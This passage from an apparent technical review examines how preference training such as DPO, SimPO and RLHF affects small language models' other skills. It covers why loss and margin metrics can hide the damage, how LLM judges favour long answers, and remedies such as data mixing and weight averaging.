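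Bai and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that size caused these losses. Models with 52 billion parameters wrote almost all the answers in the preference data, so the reward models were scoring unfamiliar text when a small model was trained. Small models were also harder to train stably, which is why the 3-billion-parameter Python model is missing from the HumanEval comparison. Some tests listed the possible answers in the prompt, a format that helped large models and hurt small ones. The KL penalty was so weak (0.001) that it did little to keep any of the models near its starting point, and Bai and colleagues suspect it was unnecessary. Even so, human raters found that RLHF made the small models more helpful.

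### Li's comparison at four sizes

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared eight algorithms in about 240 runs on Qwen2.5 models that already followed instructions, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The preference pairs came from a model's own attempts at the GSM8K training problems (self-play), and SFT used the dataset's correct solutions. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K test problems, where an answer counts only if it appears in the expected format.

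| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | – | 81.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| GRPO, token-level | 32.5% | 58.0% | – | – |

The other two algorithms, both sentence-level versions of GRPO, did worse than the token-level version, and one scored 0.15% at 0.5 billion parameters. SimPO was the worst of the preference losses at the three smaller sizes and the best at 7 billion. At 3 billion, it did worse than the untrained model. Li concludes that model size reversed the ranking and advises developers to test methods at the size they intend to use.

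Li also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 other preference losses, using five random seeds for each. After correction for the number of comparisons, only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower. The other 18 losses may still differ from DPO. ORPO averaged 4.1 points higher, but with five runs per loss and a threshold of p < 0.0026, the test would miss a real gain of that size more than half the time.

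Skills outside the training data hardly changed. Li averaged three multiple-choice tests of science knowledge and common sense (ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and WinoGrande). At 1.5 billion parameters, the untrained model scored 59.30%, and no method moved this by more than 0.29 points. At 7 billion, the largest change was a 0.56-point loss. SimPO caused the largest loss at both sizes, and its loss was bigger in the larger model, but both losses are too small to mean much.

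This is evidence that small size does not generally make the damage much worse, but the training was light. The listed settings imply about 150 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, all on school maths, whereas Bai and colleagues used more than 500,000 prompts. Multiple-choice tests can also miss a failure like the routing collapse in Yuan's experiments, where the model had to write the label itself.

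### Strict and flexible answer matching

The low scores at 3 billion parameters mostly reflect formatting. The untrained 3B model scored 10.7% under strict matching but 62.9% under flexible matching, which checks for the correct number without requiring a specific format. This table gives both scores. Its 3B results come from Li's original runs, so they differ slightly from those above.

| Size | Training | Strict | Flexible |
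|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | None | 10.7% | 62.9% |
| 3B | SFT | 18.0% | 44.3% |
| 3B | DPO | 16.5% | 42.9% |
| 3B | SimPO | 6.9% | 40.6% |
| 7B | SFT | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| 7B | DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| 7B | IPO | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| 7B | KTO | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| 7B | SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% |

Under strict matching, SFT and DPO appear to improve the 3B model. Under flexible matching, its score on the task it was trained for fell 19 points with SFT, 20 with DPO and 22 with SimPO. If those scores reflect real maths ability, these losses are among the largest in any small-model experiment, and preference optimization is not their main cause, since SFT did nearly as much damage. The losses also don't consistently grow as models get smaller, because the 1.5B model improved greatly under the same methods.

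Flexible matching probably understates SimPO's accuracy at 7 billion parameters, where it ranks SimPO fourth of five methods. A flexible matcher usually takes the last number in a reply, so it marks a correct answer wrong if the model writes another number after it. Taking the higher of each method's two scores gives SimPO 85.8%, DPO 85.0% and SFT 80.3%. SimPO therefore caught up with DPO at this size, but its lead is too small to call a reversal. Li acknowledges that formatting contributed to the change in ranking.

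### LoRA, seeds and SimPO's settings

Li trained all the weights of the smaller models but used LoRA at 7 billion parameters. To check whether LoRA changed the ranking, Li repeated three methods with LoRA at 3 billion parameters and found little difference. SFT scored 18.04% and SimPO 6.90% with both LoRA and full training, an unlikely coincidence that deserves checking. Scores at this size also depend so heavily on formatting that they are a poor test of LoRA's effect on maths. Only full training at 7 billion parameters would show whether LoRA changed the ranking there, and Li lacked the hardware.

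Li attributes the jump between the 3B and 7B LoRA runs (68 points for DPO) to scale, but the untrained models already differed by 65 points under strict matching.

The 7B ranking is effectively based on one run per method, because a software fault gave every run the same data order and changing the random seed had no effect. Li corrected the fault and repeated the main runs at 1.5B and 3B, but not at 7B. At 3B, two DPO runs with different seeds scored 12.4% and 16.5%, a wider gap than the one between SimPO and DPO at 7B. The 7B runs also took about 330 minutes each, compared with about 12 for the 3B runs. Either memory limits slowed them greatly or they involved more training than the listed settings would require.

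Li ran SimPO with unusual settings at every size, γ = 0.5 and β = 0.1. That β is at most a twentieth of the value Meng and colleagues recommend. The SimPO gradient weights each pair by σ(γ − β·g), where g is the gap between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token.

| Gap g | Weight, β = 2 and γ = 1 | Weight, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 0.50 |

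With Li's settings, training keeps pushing the two responses in each pair apart long after it has separated them. SimPO's poor results below 7 billion parameters may show how small models respond to those settings rather than to SimPO as its designers intended it.

The ranking of preference optimization methods can change with model size, even after tuning. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) retuned every method for each of three SmolLM2 models, with 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. RDPO, one of the paper's own methods, came third at 135 million, was about level with the best at 360 million, and was clearly the best at 1.7 billion. These changes in ranking are compatible with Li's broader conclusion, but they don't show that small models lose more skills.

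### Image generation at 1 and 7 billion parameters

Experiments on Janus-Pro, a family of models that both answer questions about images and generate them, give clearer evidence of extra damage in a smaller model. Janus-Pro represents each image as 576 tokens, so DPO can train it on pairs of images just as it does on pairs of texts. In *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, Rao and Rachuri (2026) trained the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions on both skills, separately and together. The understanding score counts correct details in the model's answers, from 0 to 6. The generation score, CLIPScore, measures how well an image matches its prompt, and started at 25.1 for the 1B model and 26.9 for the 7B model. The table shows the changes after training.

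| Training pairs | Understanding, 1B | Understanding, 7B | Generation, 1B | Generation, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding only | +0.38 | +0.26 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| Generation only | −0.01 | +0.01 | −0.97 | −0.13 |
| Both, equally weighted | +0.15 | −0.01 | −0.46 | +0.06 |
| Both, gradients balanced | +0.18 | +0.01 | −0.71 | +0.15 |

Every method lowered the 1B model's generation score, and none significantly changed the 7B model's. The consistent drops at 1B are weaker evidence than they seem, because they are all measured against the same 200 baseline images. If the image samples are independent, each change has a standard error of about 0.3. The drop of 0.97 is about three times that error, but the drop of 0.25 is smaller than it.

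Rao and Rachuri suggest that the smaller model has too little capacity to absorb changes to the weights that both skills share. They also found that the two skills' gradients pointed in slightly opposing directions in 80% of batches in the 1B model, compared with 48% in the 7B model. However, the average cosine between the gradients was only −0.003, and the worst damage came from training on generation alone, when there was no understanding gradient to conflict with.

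The training data could also explain the difference between the two sizes. In the generation pairs, the preferred image was a real photograph and the rejected one came from the 7B model. The 7B model also generated both answers in the understanding pairs. The 7B model therefore trained on much of its own output, while the 1B model trained on none of its own. The 1B model also gained more on understanding, so it may have moved further from its starting point. Comparing the two sizes at equal KL divergence would show whether the 1B model loses more for the same amount of change.

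### Damage that came before preference training

Preference training can also be wrongly blamed for damage from an earlier training stage. *CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adapted two Qwen3 models to reason in Cantonese. One has 8 billion parameters, and the other, 30B-A3B, has 30 billion, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. The table shows their average scores on a benchmark of Cantonese and Hong Kong knowledge.

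| Stage | 8B | 30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 69.5 | 74.4 |
| After SFT | 49.0 | 61.9 |
| After DPO | 59.2 | 64.2 |

SFT caused the damage, and DPO reversed half of it in the 8B model. Comparing only the first and last rows would have suggested that preference training lowered the smaller model's score by 10 points.

The 8B model lost more during SFT than the larger model, but their training data differed. The researchers removed the reasoning from a quarter of the 8B model's examples to preserve its ability to answer without reasoning. It learned to leave its reasoning empty and did so in 64.5% of sampled replies, compared with 13.2% for the larger model. On a quarter of the benchmark questions, the larger model kept writing until it reached the length limit, often repeating doubts about an answer it had already found.

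The benchmark asked for a single letter, but the researchers had required the preferred answer in each DPO training pair to be longer than the rejected one. The share of replies consisting of just a letter fell from 99% to 70% during SFT, and DPO reduced it to 10%. On questions about Hong Kong law, the larger model's score fell from 89% to 77% because 29 of its 84 replies didn't start with an option letter. Larger models can therefore also learn to write longer answers at the expense of following instructions.

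### Less capacity to keep tasks apart

If unrelated skills overlap more in a small network, as Young's theory predicts, training on one could disturb more of the others. Results from reward models provide some support for this. When Bai and colleagues increased the weight on harmlessness tenfold, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a 13-million-parameter reward model and by 1.5% in a 52-billion-parameter one.

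In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that some preference pairs are too difficult for small models. They measured a pair's difficulty by its loss under DPO models that hadn't trained on it, then trained Qwen2.5 models on the pairs in order from easiest to hardest. The 3-billion-parameter model performed best after 64% of the data, and the 14-billion-parameter model after 81%. Bad labels don't seem to explain the later decline, because a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's performance still declined when the researchers reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs. Changing the learning rate didn't help either.

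In this design, though, a model that has used more of the data has also trained for longer. The 3B model may have peaked earlier because it drifted faster, as the smallest Pythia model did at a given β. If the experiment were repeated with the pairs in random order and the 3B model still peaked well before the 14B model, difficulty would not be needed to explain the gap. The study measured the general quality of answers, so it leaves open whether small models lose more of the skills that the preference data never covered.

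*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* also suggests that preference training needs enough model capacity to work. It found tiny gains from training a GPT-2-sized model on 97 pairs of sonnets, and a collapse when 65 prompts were expanded into 325 pairs. The study used very little data and didn't vary model size, so the shortage of data could explain both results.

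Other evidence counts against limited capacity as a general explanation for the damage. Li's 1.5B model kept its general skills, the two policies in the 2022 reward-model experiments peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and displacement occurred at 8 billion parameters as well as at 1 billion.

Testing whether capacity itself matters requires models of different sizes that start with the same skills. The Pythia models allow this comparison because their developers published checkpoints from throughout the original training. A researcher could choose an unfinished 6.9-billion-parameter checkpoint that scores about the same as the finished 1-billion-parameter model, give both the same preference training, and compare how much their task scores fall at equal KL. If the smaller model's scores still fell more, limited capacity would be a likely cause.

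### A weaker starting model

Small models usually begin preference training with less knowledge and less reliable behaviour, and these may matter more than size. A small disturbance is enough to make a model fail at a task it can barely do. Li's 3B model could solve most of the maths problems before training but rarely used the required format, so its initial formatting largely determined its scores.

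Pant's experiment on a 350-million-parameter model offers weak support for the idea that small size makes the damage worse. DPO applied directly to the untuned model lowered the share of harmless answers from 42% to 36%, a drop of only three answers on 50 prompts. SFT alone raised the share to 48%, and adding DPO after SFT lowered it to 44%.

Models of equal size can react very differently to preference optimization, and the weaker one is not always the more fragile. In the experiments by Sinha and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B collapsed under ORPO and SmolLM3-3B did not, although Llama had started well ahead.

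Researchers could also test this explanation by giving the same preference training to an early and a late checkpoint of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, which differ in starting skill but not in size. If the early checkpoint lost more task performance, that would show that part of the apparent effect of size comes from weaker starting skill.

### Preference data from larger models

Developers often train small models on answers written by much larger ones. Many of those answers are improbable under the small model, which makes the squeezing effect more likely. A reward model trained on the larger models' answers must also score small-model answers that differ from its training data. The two clearest reports of greater damage at small sizes, the RLHF experiments of 2022 and the Janus-Pro comparison, both have this problem.

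DPO on UltraFeedback did little harm in Sinha and colleagues' experiments, even though the answers came from other models. Training on a model's own answers can still do harm. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, both models refused much less often after training on refusals they had written themselves.

The missing experiment would vary both model size and the source of the data. A 1B and a 7B model from the same family would each answer the same prompts twice, and the same judge would label both sets of pairs. Each model would then train once on its own pairs and once on the other's. If unfamiliar data is the cause, the 1B model should degrade much less when it trains on its own answers, and the 7B model should degrade more when it trains on the 1B model's. The experiment would also have to match the quality gap between preferred and rejected answers across the two sets, because a weak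 model's two attempts may both be poor.

### Reliance on simple features

The Pythia experiments suggested that the smallest model relied most on answer length. If such a model then had to reply with a label or a single letter, its habit of writing long answers would count as a lost skill.

No experiment has yet connected these two steps across model sizes. The Pythia study measured length but not the loss of other skills, and the Cantonese experiment found a severe loss of short answers in models of 8 billion parameters or more. A direct test would train models of several sizes on two versions of the same preference data, one in which preferred answers are usually longer and one balanced for length within each level of quality. It would then measure accuracy on tasks that need very short replies. If the smallest models' reliance on length causes the extra damage, balancing the data should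 help them most.

### Settings tuned for larger models

The best training settings also depend on size. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) reports DPO runs on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters over a grid of learning rates and values of β. At 4 billion parameters, the best combination tested scored 176 Elo points above the SFT model. The worst scored 295 points below the best, or about 119 below the SFT model, which means it would win only about a third of comparisons with that model. A researcher who tried only the worst combination could easily conclude that DPO harms 4-billion-parameter models.

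The best learning rate for chat quality rose between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and then fell steadily up to 14 billion. Over most of this range, a rate taken from a larger model would be too low, which should leave a small model undertrained rather than damaged, contrary to the usual worry. Using a larger model's settings is still risky, because the ranking of combinations of settings sometimes changed sharply between neighbouring sizes and also depended on the dataset.

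The best settings also depended on the skill. With β at 0.01, the 4-billion-parameter model did best on chat at a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷, but it did best on tests with fixed answers, such as maths and science questions, at the higher rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶.

Li used one learning rate and one β per method at every size, and so cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of unsuitable settings. A fair comparison would tune the settings for each size, then compare the skills lost by models that had gained equally on the preference task. Below about 1 billion parameters, it would also need tests with checkable answers, because language-model judges may disagree at that size. Two judges ranked the settings almost identically for every Qwen3 model of 1.7 billion parameters or more, but at 0.6 billion their rankings had a correlation of −0.27.

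## Why training metrics fail to show the damage

A developer running DPO usually watches the loss, preference accuracy and preference margin. All three can improve while the model gets worse, because they summarise the same quantity on stored pairs of answers and don't depend on what the model writes.

### What a training log records

For each pair, the training software computes the preference margin m. The log then shows:

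- the loss, which is the average of −log σ(m);
- the accuracy, which is the share of pairs with m above zero;
- the margin, which is the average of m.

Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers a widely used training library, defines accuracy and margin this way and multiplies both answers' implicit rewards by β. Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a guide to that company's training service, describes accuracy as how often the model prefers the chosen response. That wording is easy to misread, because a pair counts as correct if training has raised the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, even if the rejected answer is still far more probable.

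In the earlier worked example, both answers lost probability, but the rejected one lost far more. That result looks perfect on all three measures. The only sign of the problem is the preferred answer's own reward of −0.5, which both companies' tools log separately.

The average margin can also rise while some pairs get worse. Suppose every pair has a margin of 0.5, and further training moves half of them to 5 and the other half to −0.5. The average margin rises from 0.5 to 2.25, while accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

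Some researchers choose models by reward margin. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) kept the DPO checkpoint with the largest margin in an attempt to stop before the answers became repetitive. The rewards of both the chosen and rejected answers were still rising in that run, so this choice was safer than it would be if both were falling.

### Loss and accuracy against win rate

Rafailov and colleagues plotted each Pythia checkpoint's win rate against its preference accuracy and its loss. With DPO and SLiC, they found little or no relation. With IPO, higher accuracy went with slightly higher win rates, but only because larger models did better on both. Among models of the same size, accuracy did not predict the win rate, and the results for loss were similar.

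Noise in the win rates would weaken any correlation with training metrics. Loss values are also hard to compare between runs with different β. But β does not explain why accuracy failed, because accuracy depends only on whether the margin is positive, and multiplying by β cannot change that.

In their Qwen3 experiments, Mahadik and colleagues measured the loss on 1,300 held-out pairs. At each model size, they picked the settings with the lowest loss and measured how far the resulting model fell short, on a scale from 0 for the best settings tried to 1 for the worst. The average shortfall was 0.62 on chat benchmarks and 0.50 on tests with fixed answers. Picking settings at random would give about 0.5 if scores were evenly spread. At 0.6 billion parameters, the settings with the lowest loss produced the worst chat model of all those tried.

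They also compared learning rates separately at each β, so that the losses were comparable. The rank correlation between low loss and overall performance still ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across model sizes. Some comparisons used only three learning rates, so the individual correlations mean little. The loss was somewhat informative at 1.7 billion parameters, where its average correlation with chat scores was 0.50, but a developer can't know in advance whether it will be informative for a given model.

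### How often models rank answers correctly

A stricter measure is ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. In May 2024, *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* reported that well-known open models, including Llama-2-7B-Chat and Zephyr-7B-DPO, scored below 60% on most of the common preference datasets. On one dataset, four such models scored 40–42%. Preferred answers tend to be longer, and longer text is less probable, which helps explain scores below 50%. Dividing log-probabilities by answer length raised the four scores to 53–54%. Without that correction, perfect optimization would have given 93–99%, assuming a β in the middle of the plausible range.

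The same researchers then trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B with DPO. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs when the validation loss reached its minimum. The loss had fallen mainly because training widened the gap between the two responses in pairs the model already ranked correctly.

They also showed that if the rejected answer's log-probability starts c above the preferred answer's, the model ranks the pair correctly only once the pair's loss is at or below −log σ(βc). With β = 0.1, the loss must fall from 0.693 to 0.20 for a gap of 15, and to 0.018 for a gap of 40. A loss of 0.5 would look like progress on a chart but leave both pairs in the wrong order.

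Ranking accuracy is also an unreliable guide to quality, and the researchers do not recommend using it as one. Early in Pythia-2.8B's training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together, but as the weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell. Test loss was still improving at that stage, so the usual protection against overfitting, stopping when test loss rises, would not have caught the decline.

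### Pollanen's sweep of β

In January 2026, Pollanen tested whether the margin tracks specific skills. Pollanen trained Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B with LoRA for 200 steps at each of 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1, then tested them on 14 short probes: three on logic, three on arithmetic, four on output format, two on resisting false claims and two on negation. A probe's score is the average log-probability per token of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one, so a positive score means the model favours the correct answer.

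The table shows part of the Mistral sweep. The last column divides the reported margin by β.

| β | Logic | Format | Negation | Preference margin | Margin ÷ β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | −0.40 | +4.44 | +4.25 | 1.4 | 2,800 |
| 0.001 | −0.65 | −0.62 | +3.59 | 3.1 | 3,100 |
| 0.004 | −0.33 | −0.52 | +3.88 | 5.8 | 1,450 |
| 0.008 | +0.16 | −1.11 | +3.61 | 7.3 | 913 |
| 0.012 | +0.15 | −1.09 | +3.67 | 4.5 | 375 |
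| 0.020 | −0.02 | −1.17 | +3.17 | 5.0 | 250 |
| 0.100 | −0.38 | −1.24 | +2.02 | 8.3 | 83 |

The main result is a correlation of −0.91 between margin and logic score in LLaMA-2-7B. Pollanen concludes that choosing a model by margin can select one with impaired reasoning. In Mistral-7B, the correlation between margin and logic score was +0.27, but format and negation scores fell as the margin rose, with correlations of −0.70 and −0.64. The format correlation weakens to about −0.57 without the run at the lowest β.

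Three probes are too few to measure logic. At β = 0.01, Mistral scored −0.62, +2.38 and −1.62 on them, so its average was slightly positive only because of one syllogism. Pollanen describes LLaMA's logic profile as flat, and LLaMA scored −0.95 at β = 0.01. The −0.91 correlation therefore seems to reflect small shifts in an already poor score rather than the loss of an ability the model had.

Margins are also hard to compare between runs, because standard software multiplies the margin by β and Pollanen does not state whether the reported margins include this factor. If they do, the last column of the table shows how far the two answers moved apart, and they moved furthest at low β. That would reverse Pollanen's reading of β as pressure. Dividing all 13 Mistral margins by β also changes their correlation with logic from +0.27 to about −0.61. The LLaMA correlation could change just as much,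 so it needs the same check. Scores for the untrained models would show which end of the sweep stayed closer to the starting point.

The study's own figures conflict with Pollanen's claim that a standard benchmark hid the decline. Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K peaked at β = 0.02. Pollanen describes the logic scores at that setting as strongly negative, but the score in the table is −0.02, the fourth-highest of the 13 runs.

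The study also reports lasting damage from exposure to high β. Pollanen trained Mistral for 200 steps at β = 0.01, or for 200 steps at 0.02 followed by 200 at 0.01, using five random seeds for each:

| Probe | 0.01 only | 0.02, then 0.01 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resisting false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

The second group trained for twice as long, so the extra steps could explain the difference. Separating the two causes would take a third group trained for 400 steps at β = 0.01.

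These results also show how unreliable single runs are. In the main sweep, the one run at β = 0.01 scored +1.25 on resisting false claims, but the five runs with the same β and number of steps averaged −0.75. Pollanen's advice to test skills directly and repeat runs is sound, but the study does not establish that larger margins generally go with worse reasoning.

### A fivefold margin with little gain in accuracy

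A margin can also exaggerate what a model has learned without any skill getting worse. Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *MedLLM*, trained a medical model with only 0.1 billion parameters. After SFT on each set of exam questions, they ran DPO with β = 0.1, pairing the correct answer with each wrong one. The average log-probability gap between correct and incorrect answers grew 5.2 times, from 0.10 to 0.54. Accuracy changed much less:

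| Test | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (medical subjects) | 29.7% | 32.4% |
| PubMedQA | 57.9% | 58.2% |
| MedMCQA | 33.9% | 34.9% |
| MedQA | 26.6% | 28.1% |
| Average | 37.0% | 38.4% |

Multiplying every gap by 5.2 would widen the average gap just as much without changing any answers, because the model picks the most probable option. It would also make the model more confident in most of its wrong answers.

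The ratio is also large mainly because the gap started near zero. A gap of 0.10 makes the correct answer 1.1 times as probable as a wrong one, and a gap of 0.54 makes it 1.7 times as probable. On MedMCQA, the validation loss fell only to 0.661 from the 0.693 at which every DPO run starts.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that DPO sharpened distinctions the model could already make and added little knowledge. The results are consistent with this, although light training could also explain the small gains. A similar mismatch appeared earlier in the project, when continued training on medical text halved perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) but left average test accuracy at about 30%.

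### The preferred answer's own reward

Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, proposes watching the sign of the preferred answer's reward instead of the margin. Tang trained Qwen3.5-9B, slightly above the small-model range, on 161 pairs of customer-service actions and compared 16 DPO configurations. Three of them show the pattern:

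| Preferred answer's reward | Margin | Preference accuracy | Result on customer-service tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% | Better in airline, retail and banking |
| −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% | Banking score collapsed to 0.01 |
| −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% | Severe losses in airline and retail |

Of the three models, the one with the largest margin and the highest accuracy suffered severe forgetting. A negative reward is a sign of likelihood displacement. The damaged models also trained for longer, and one of them used a higher learning rate, so the negative reward could be a symptom of overtraining rather than the cause of the damage.

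Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment showed that a negative reward does not always mean harm. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates first rose and then fell as held-out preferred answers lost probability. A falling reward is therefore a good reason to read the model's answers, but the model should not be rejected on that basis alone.

Even a high training reward does not measure performance on prompts the log does not cover. An earlier version of Tang's model trained without the planning instructions it later received in use, and its average task score fell from 0.349 to 0.296 when it ran with them.

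### Judges that favour long answers

Win rates depend on what the model writes, but the judge can share the bias that distorted training. If preference training makes answers longer and the judge scores longer answers higher, the win rate can rise while the answers get worse.

Suppose a judge who ignored length would prefer the trained model's answers 45% of the time, or log-odds of −0.2. If the extra length adds 0.5 to a biased judge's log-odds, the total becomes +0.3 and the win rate rises to 57%. A developer would think the model had improved when it had become worse. The problem is worse when the same judge also labelled the training pairs, because the model has then trained on the preference that inflates its score.

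Length bias varies between judge models. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested four models on pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other. Three favoured the padded answer, with scores from +0.24 to +0.44, while Claude slightly favoured the unpadded one, at −0.12. All four chose a complete answer over a truncated one at least 88% of the time, so the three biased judges could recognise substance but also rewarded length. In spoken dialogue, *MTalk-Bench* (2025) found that humans also preferred longer responses, with a measured preference of 12.9%, compared with 17.3% for judge models.

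Long answers can also be harder to judge on some tasks. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that judges' accuracy generally declined with length on three of its six datasets, while on another some judges did better with longer text. A judge's accuracy on one task is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on another.

The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2.0 is meant to remove the bias statistically. According to He and colleagues, it fits a logistic regression to the judge's choices, with the difference in length as one input, and then sets that difference to zero. In the example above, this would recover the 45%. The correction is only as good as the regression's fit to the judge's behavior, and it doesn't remove biases towards tone or layout.

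Developers can also measure a judge's bias directly. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses pairs with known correct choices and calculates length bias as the judge's accuracy when the longer answer is better minus its accuracy when the shorter one is better. A judge that scores 85% on the first group and 60% on the second has a length bias of 25 points. With 100 pairs in each group, the standard error of that difference is about 6 points, small enough to detect a bias that large.

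### An evaluation routine

The following routine checks for failures that don't appear in a training log. Most of it takes little compute for a model with a few billion parameters.

1. Choose the tests before training, and include tasks that the preference pairs do not touch. The tests should cover several forms of answer, such as a single label, structured output, a worked maths solution and ordinary prose. Chat benchmarks alone would miss a collapse like the one in Yuan's routing task. Score the model immediately before preference training, so that damage from SFT does not count against DPO.

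2. Log the average log-probability of preferred and rejected answers separately on held-out pairs, without multiplying by β. If the preferred answers fall, generate answers to the same prompts and read them to find out where the probability went.

3. Measure KL divergence on the model's own answers to a few hundred held-out prompts, since β alone does not show how far the model has moved. Record the average answer length from the same samples.

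4. Score each fixed-answer task with both a strict matcher and a tolerant one that accepts equivalent forms. A drop on the strict score alone points to a change of format, as in Yuan's extraction task, while a drop on both suggests a lost skill.

5. Train with at least three random seeds once the settings look promising, and report every result. Check that the seeds really change the run, since Li's study found that a software fault had made them ineffective.

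6. Use an equivalence test with a tolerance fixed in advance, as Yuan did, before claiming that training preserved a skill. Suppose 10% of answers switch between right and wrong, equally in both directions. With a tolerance of 5 points, about 340 questions give an 80% chance of passing when accuracy has not changed. A tolerance of 2 points needs about 2,100. These figures cover variation between questions only, so the results should also hold across seeds.

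7. For open-ended answers, use two judges from different model families, show each pair in both orders, and report length-controlled as well as raw win rates. Have people check a sample, especially where the judges disagree.

8. Test saved checkpoints as well as the final model. In Mahadik and colleagues' experiments, the ranking of settings after 30% of training had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking, so short runs can eliminate many poor settings. Keep a separate set of questions for the chosen model, because picking the best of many checkpoints on the same questions inflates its score.

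## Keeping general skills during preference training

Developers can change the training data, the loss, the size of the updates or the finished weights to protect skills that the preference pairs do not cover. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on tasks with checkable answers, and have compared SFT with reinforcement learning more often than they have tested DPO.

### Mixing in earlier training data

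The oldest remedy is to keep training on some of the earlier material. The loss becomes

L = L_pref + γ · L_old,

where L_old is the ordinary next-token loss on earlier text and γ sets its weight. When preference updates start to raise the loss on that text, the second term pulls the weights back. An SFT term looks similar, but it rewards only the preferred answers in the preference data and so gives other tasks no direct protection.

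OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT (2022), a family of RLHF models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, after reinforcement learning lowered their scores on reading comprehension and translation. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a γ of at least 20 reversed the losses on two reading tests, SQuAD and DROP, but raising the KL penalty to 100 times its usual value did not. The KL penalty applies only to the prompts used in preference training, while mixing trains the model directly on other kinds of text.

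OpenAI processed eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement-learning episode, so the method adds a lot of computation. It also requires the original data or a good substitute, and it protects only the skills covered by the mixture. Ordinary web text would probably not have preserved the routing labels in Yuan's experiment, but a few hundred routing examples might have.

### Averaging weights

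Weight averaging repairs a model after training. It combines each weight with its value in an earlier checkpoint:

θ_merged = (1 − α) · θ_trained + α · θ_earlier.

Merging can help because damage to an old skill grows roughly with the square of the distance the weights have moved, while the gain from preference training grows more nearly in proportion to that distance. The merged model keeps about 90% of the gain and 81% of the damage with α = 0.1, and 50% of the gain and 25% of the damage with α = 0.5. These figures assume that the earlier checkpoint was close to the best weights for the old skill.

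In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2024), Yong Lin and colleagues tested simple averaging on a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model. It gave a better trade-off between raising reward and keeping old skills than the other methods they compared.

Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) reports that preference training improved a 3-billion-parameter model's maths, coding, chat and several other skills, but the model did worse on RULER, a test of using information in very long texts. The developers averaged several preference-trained checkpoints, then combined 90% of the result with 10% of an earlier checkpoint that still handled long texts well. The merged model regained the base model's RULER score on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens.

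Hugging Face traced that loss mainly to an earlier stage of training on reasoning, not to preference training, and noted that the preference data stopped at 24,000 tokens. The case therefore shows that averaging can restore a lost skill, but not how well it repairs damage from preference training. The recovery was also larger than the 19% reduction in damage that the simple estimate predicts for α = 0.1.

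Averaging requires only a saved checkpoint and enough testing to choose α, with no further training. The two checkpoints must have the same architecture and a shared training history.

### Sampling answers from the current model

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT with GRPO on models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model trained on one task: following instructions, answering general-knowledge questions, or combining numbers to reach a target. The researchers then tested it on the other tasks, as well as on maths and safety. The table shows the average drop on those other tasks, in percentage points, for each training task.

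| Model | Training | Instructions | Knowledge | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | SFT on a 70B model's answers | 26.2 | 28.9 | 24.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | SFT on its own initial answers | 6.9 | 34.6 | 25.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GRPO | 1.6 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | SFT on a 70B model's answers | 6.2 | 11.9 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | SFT on its own initial answers | 3.0 | 14.0 | 19.5 |
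| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

GRPO caused little forgetting even without a KL penalty, except when Llama models trained on instructions. A simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm also preserved most skills. Chen and colleagues therefore attribute the limited forgetting to on-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the model as it trains.

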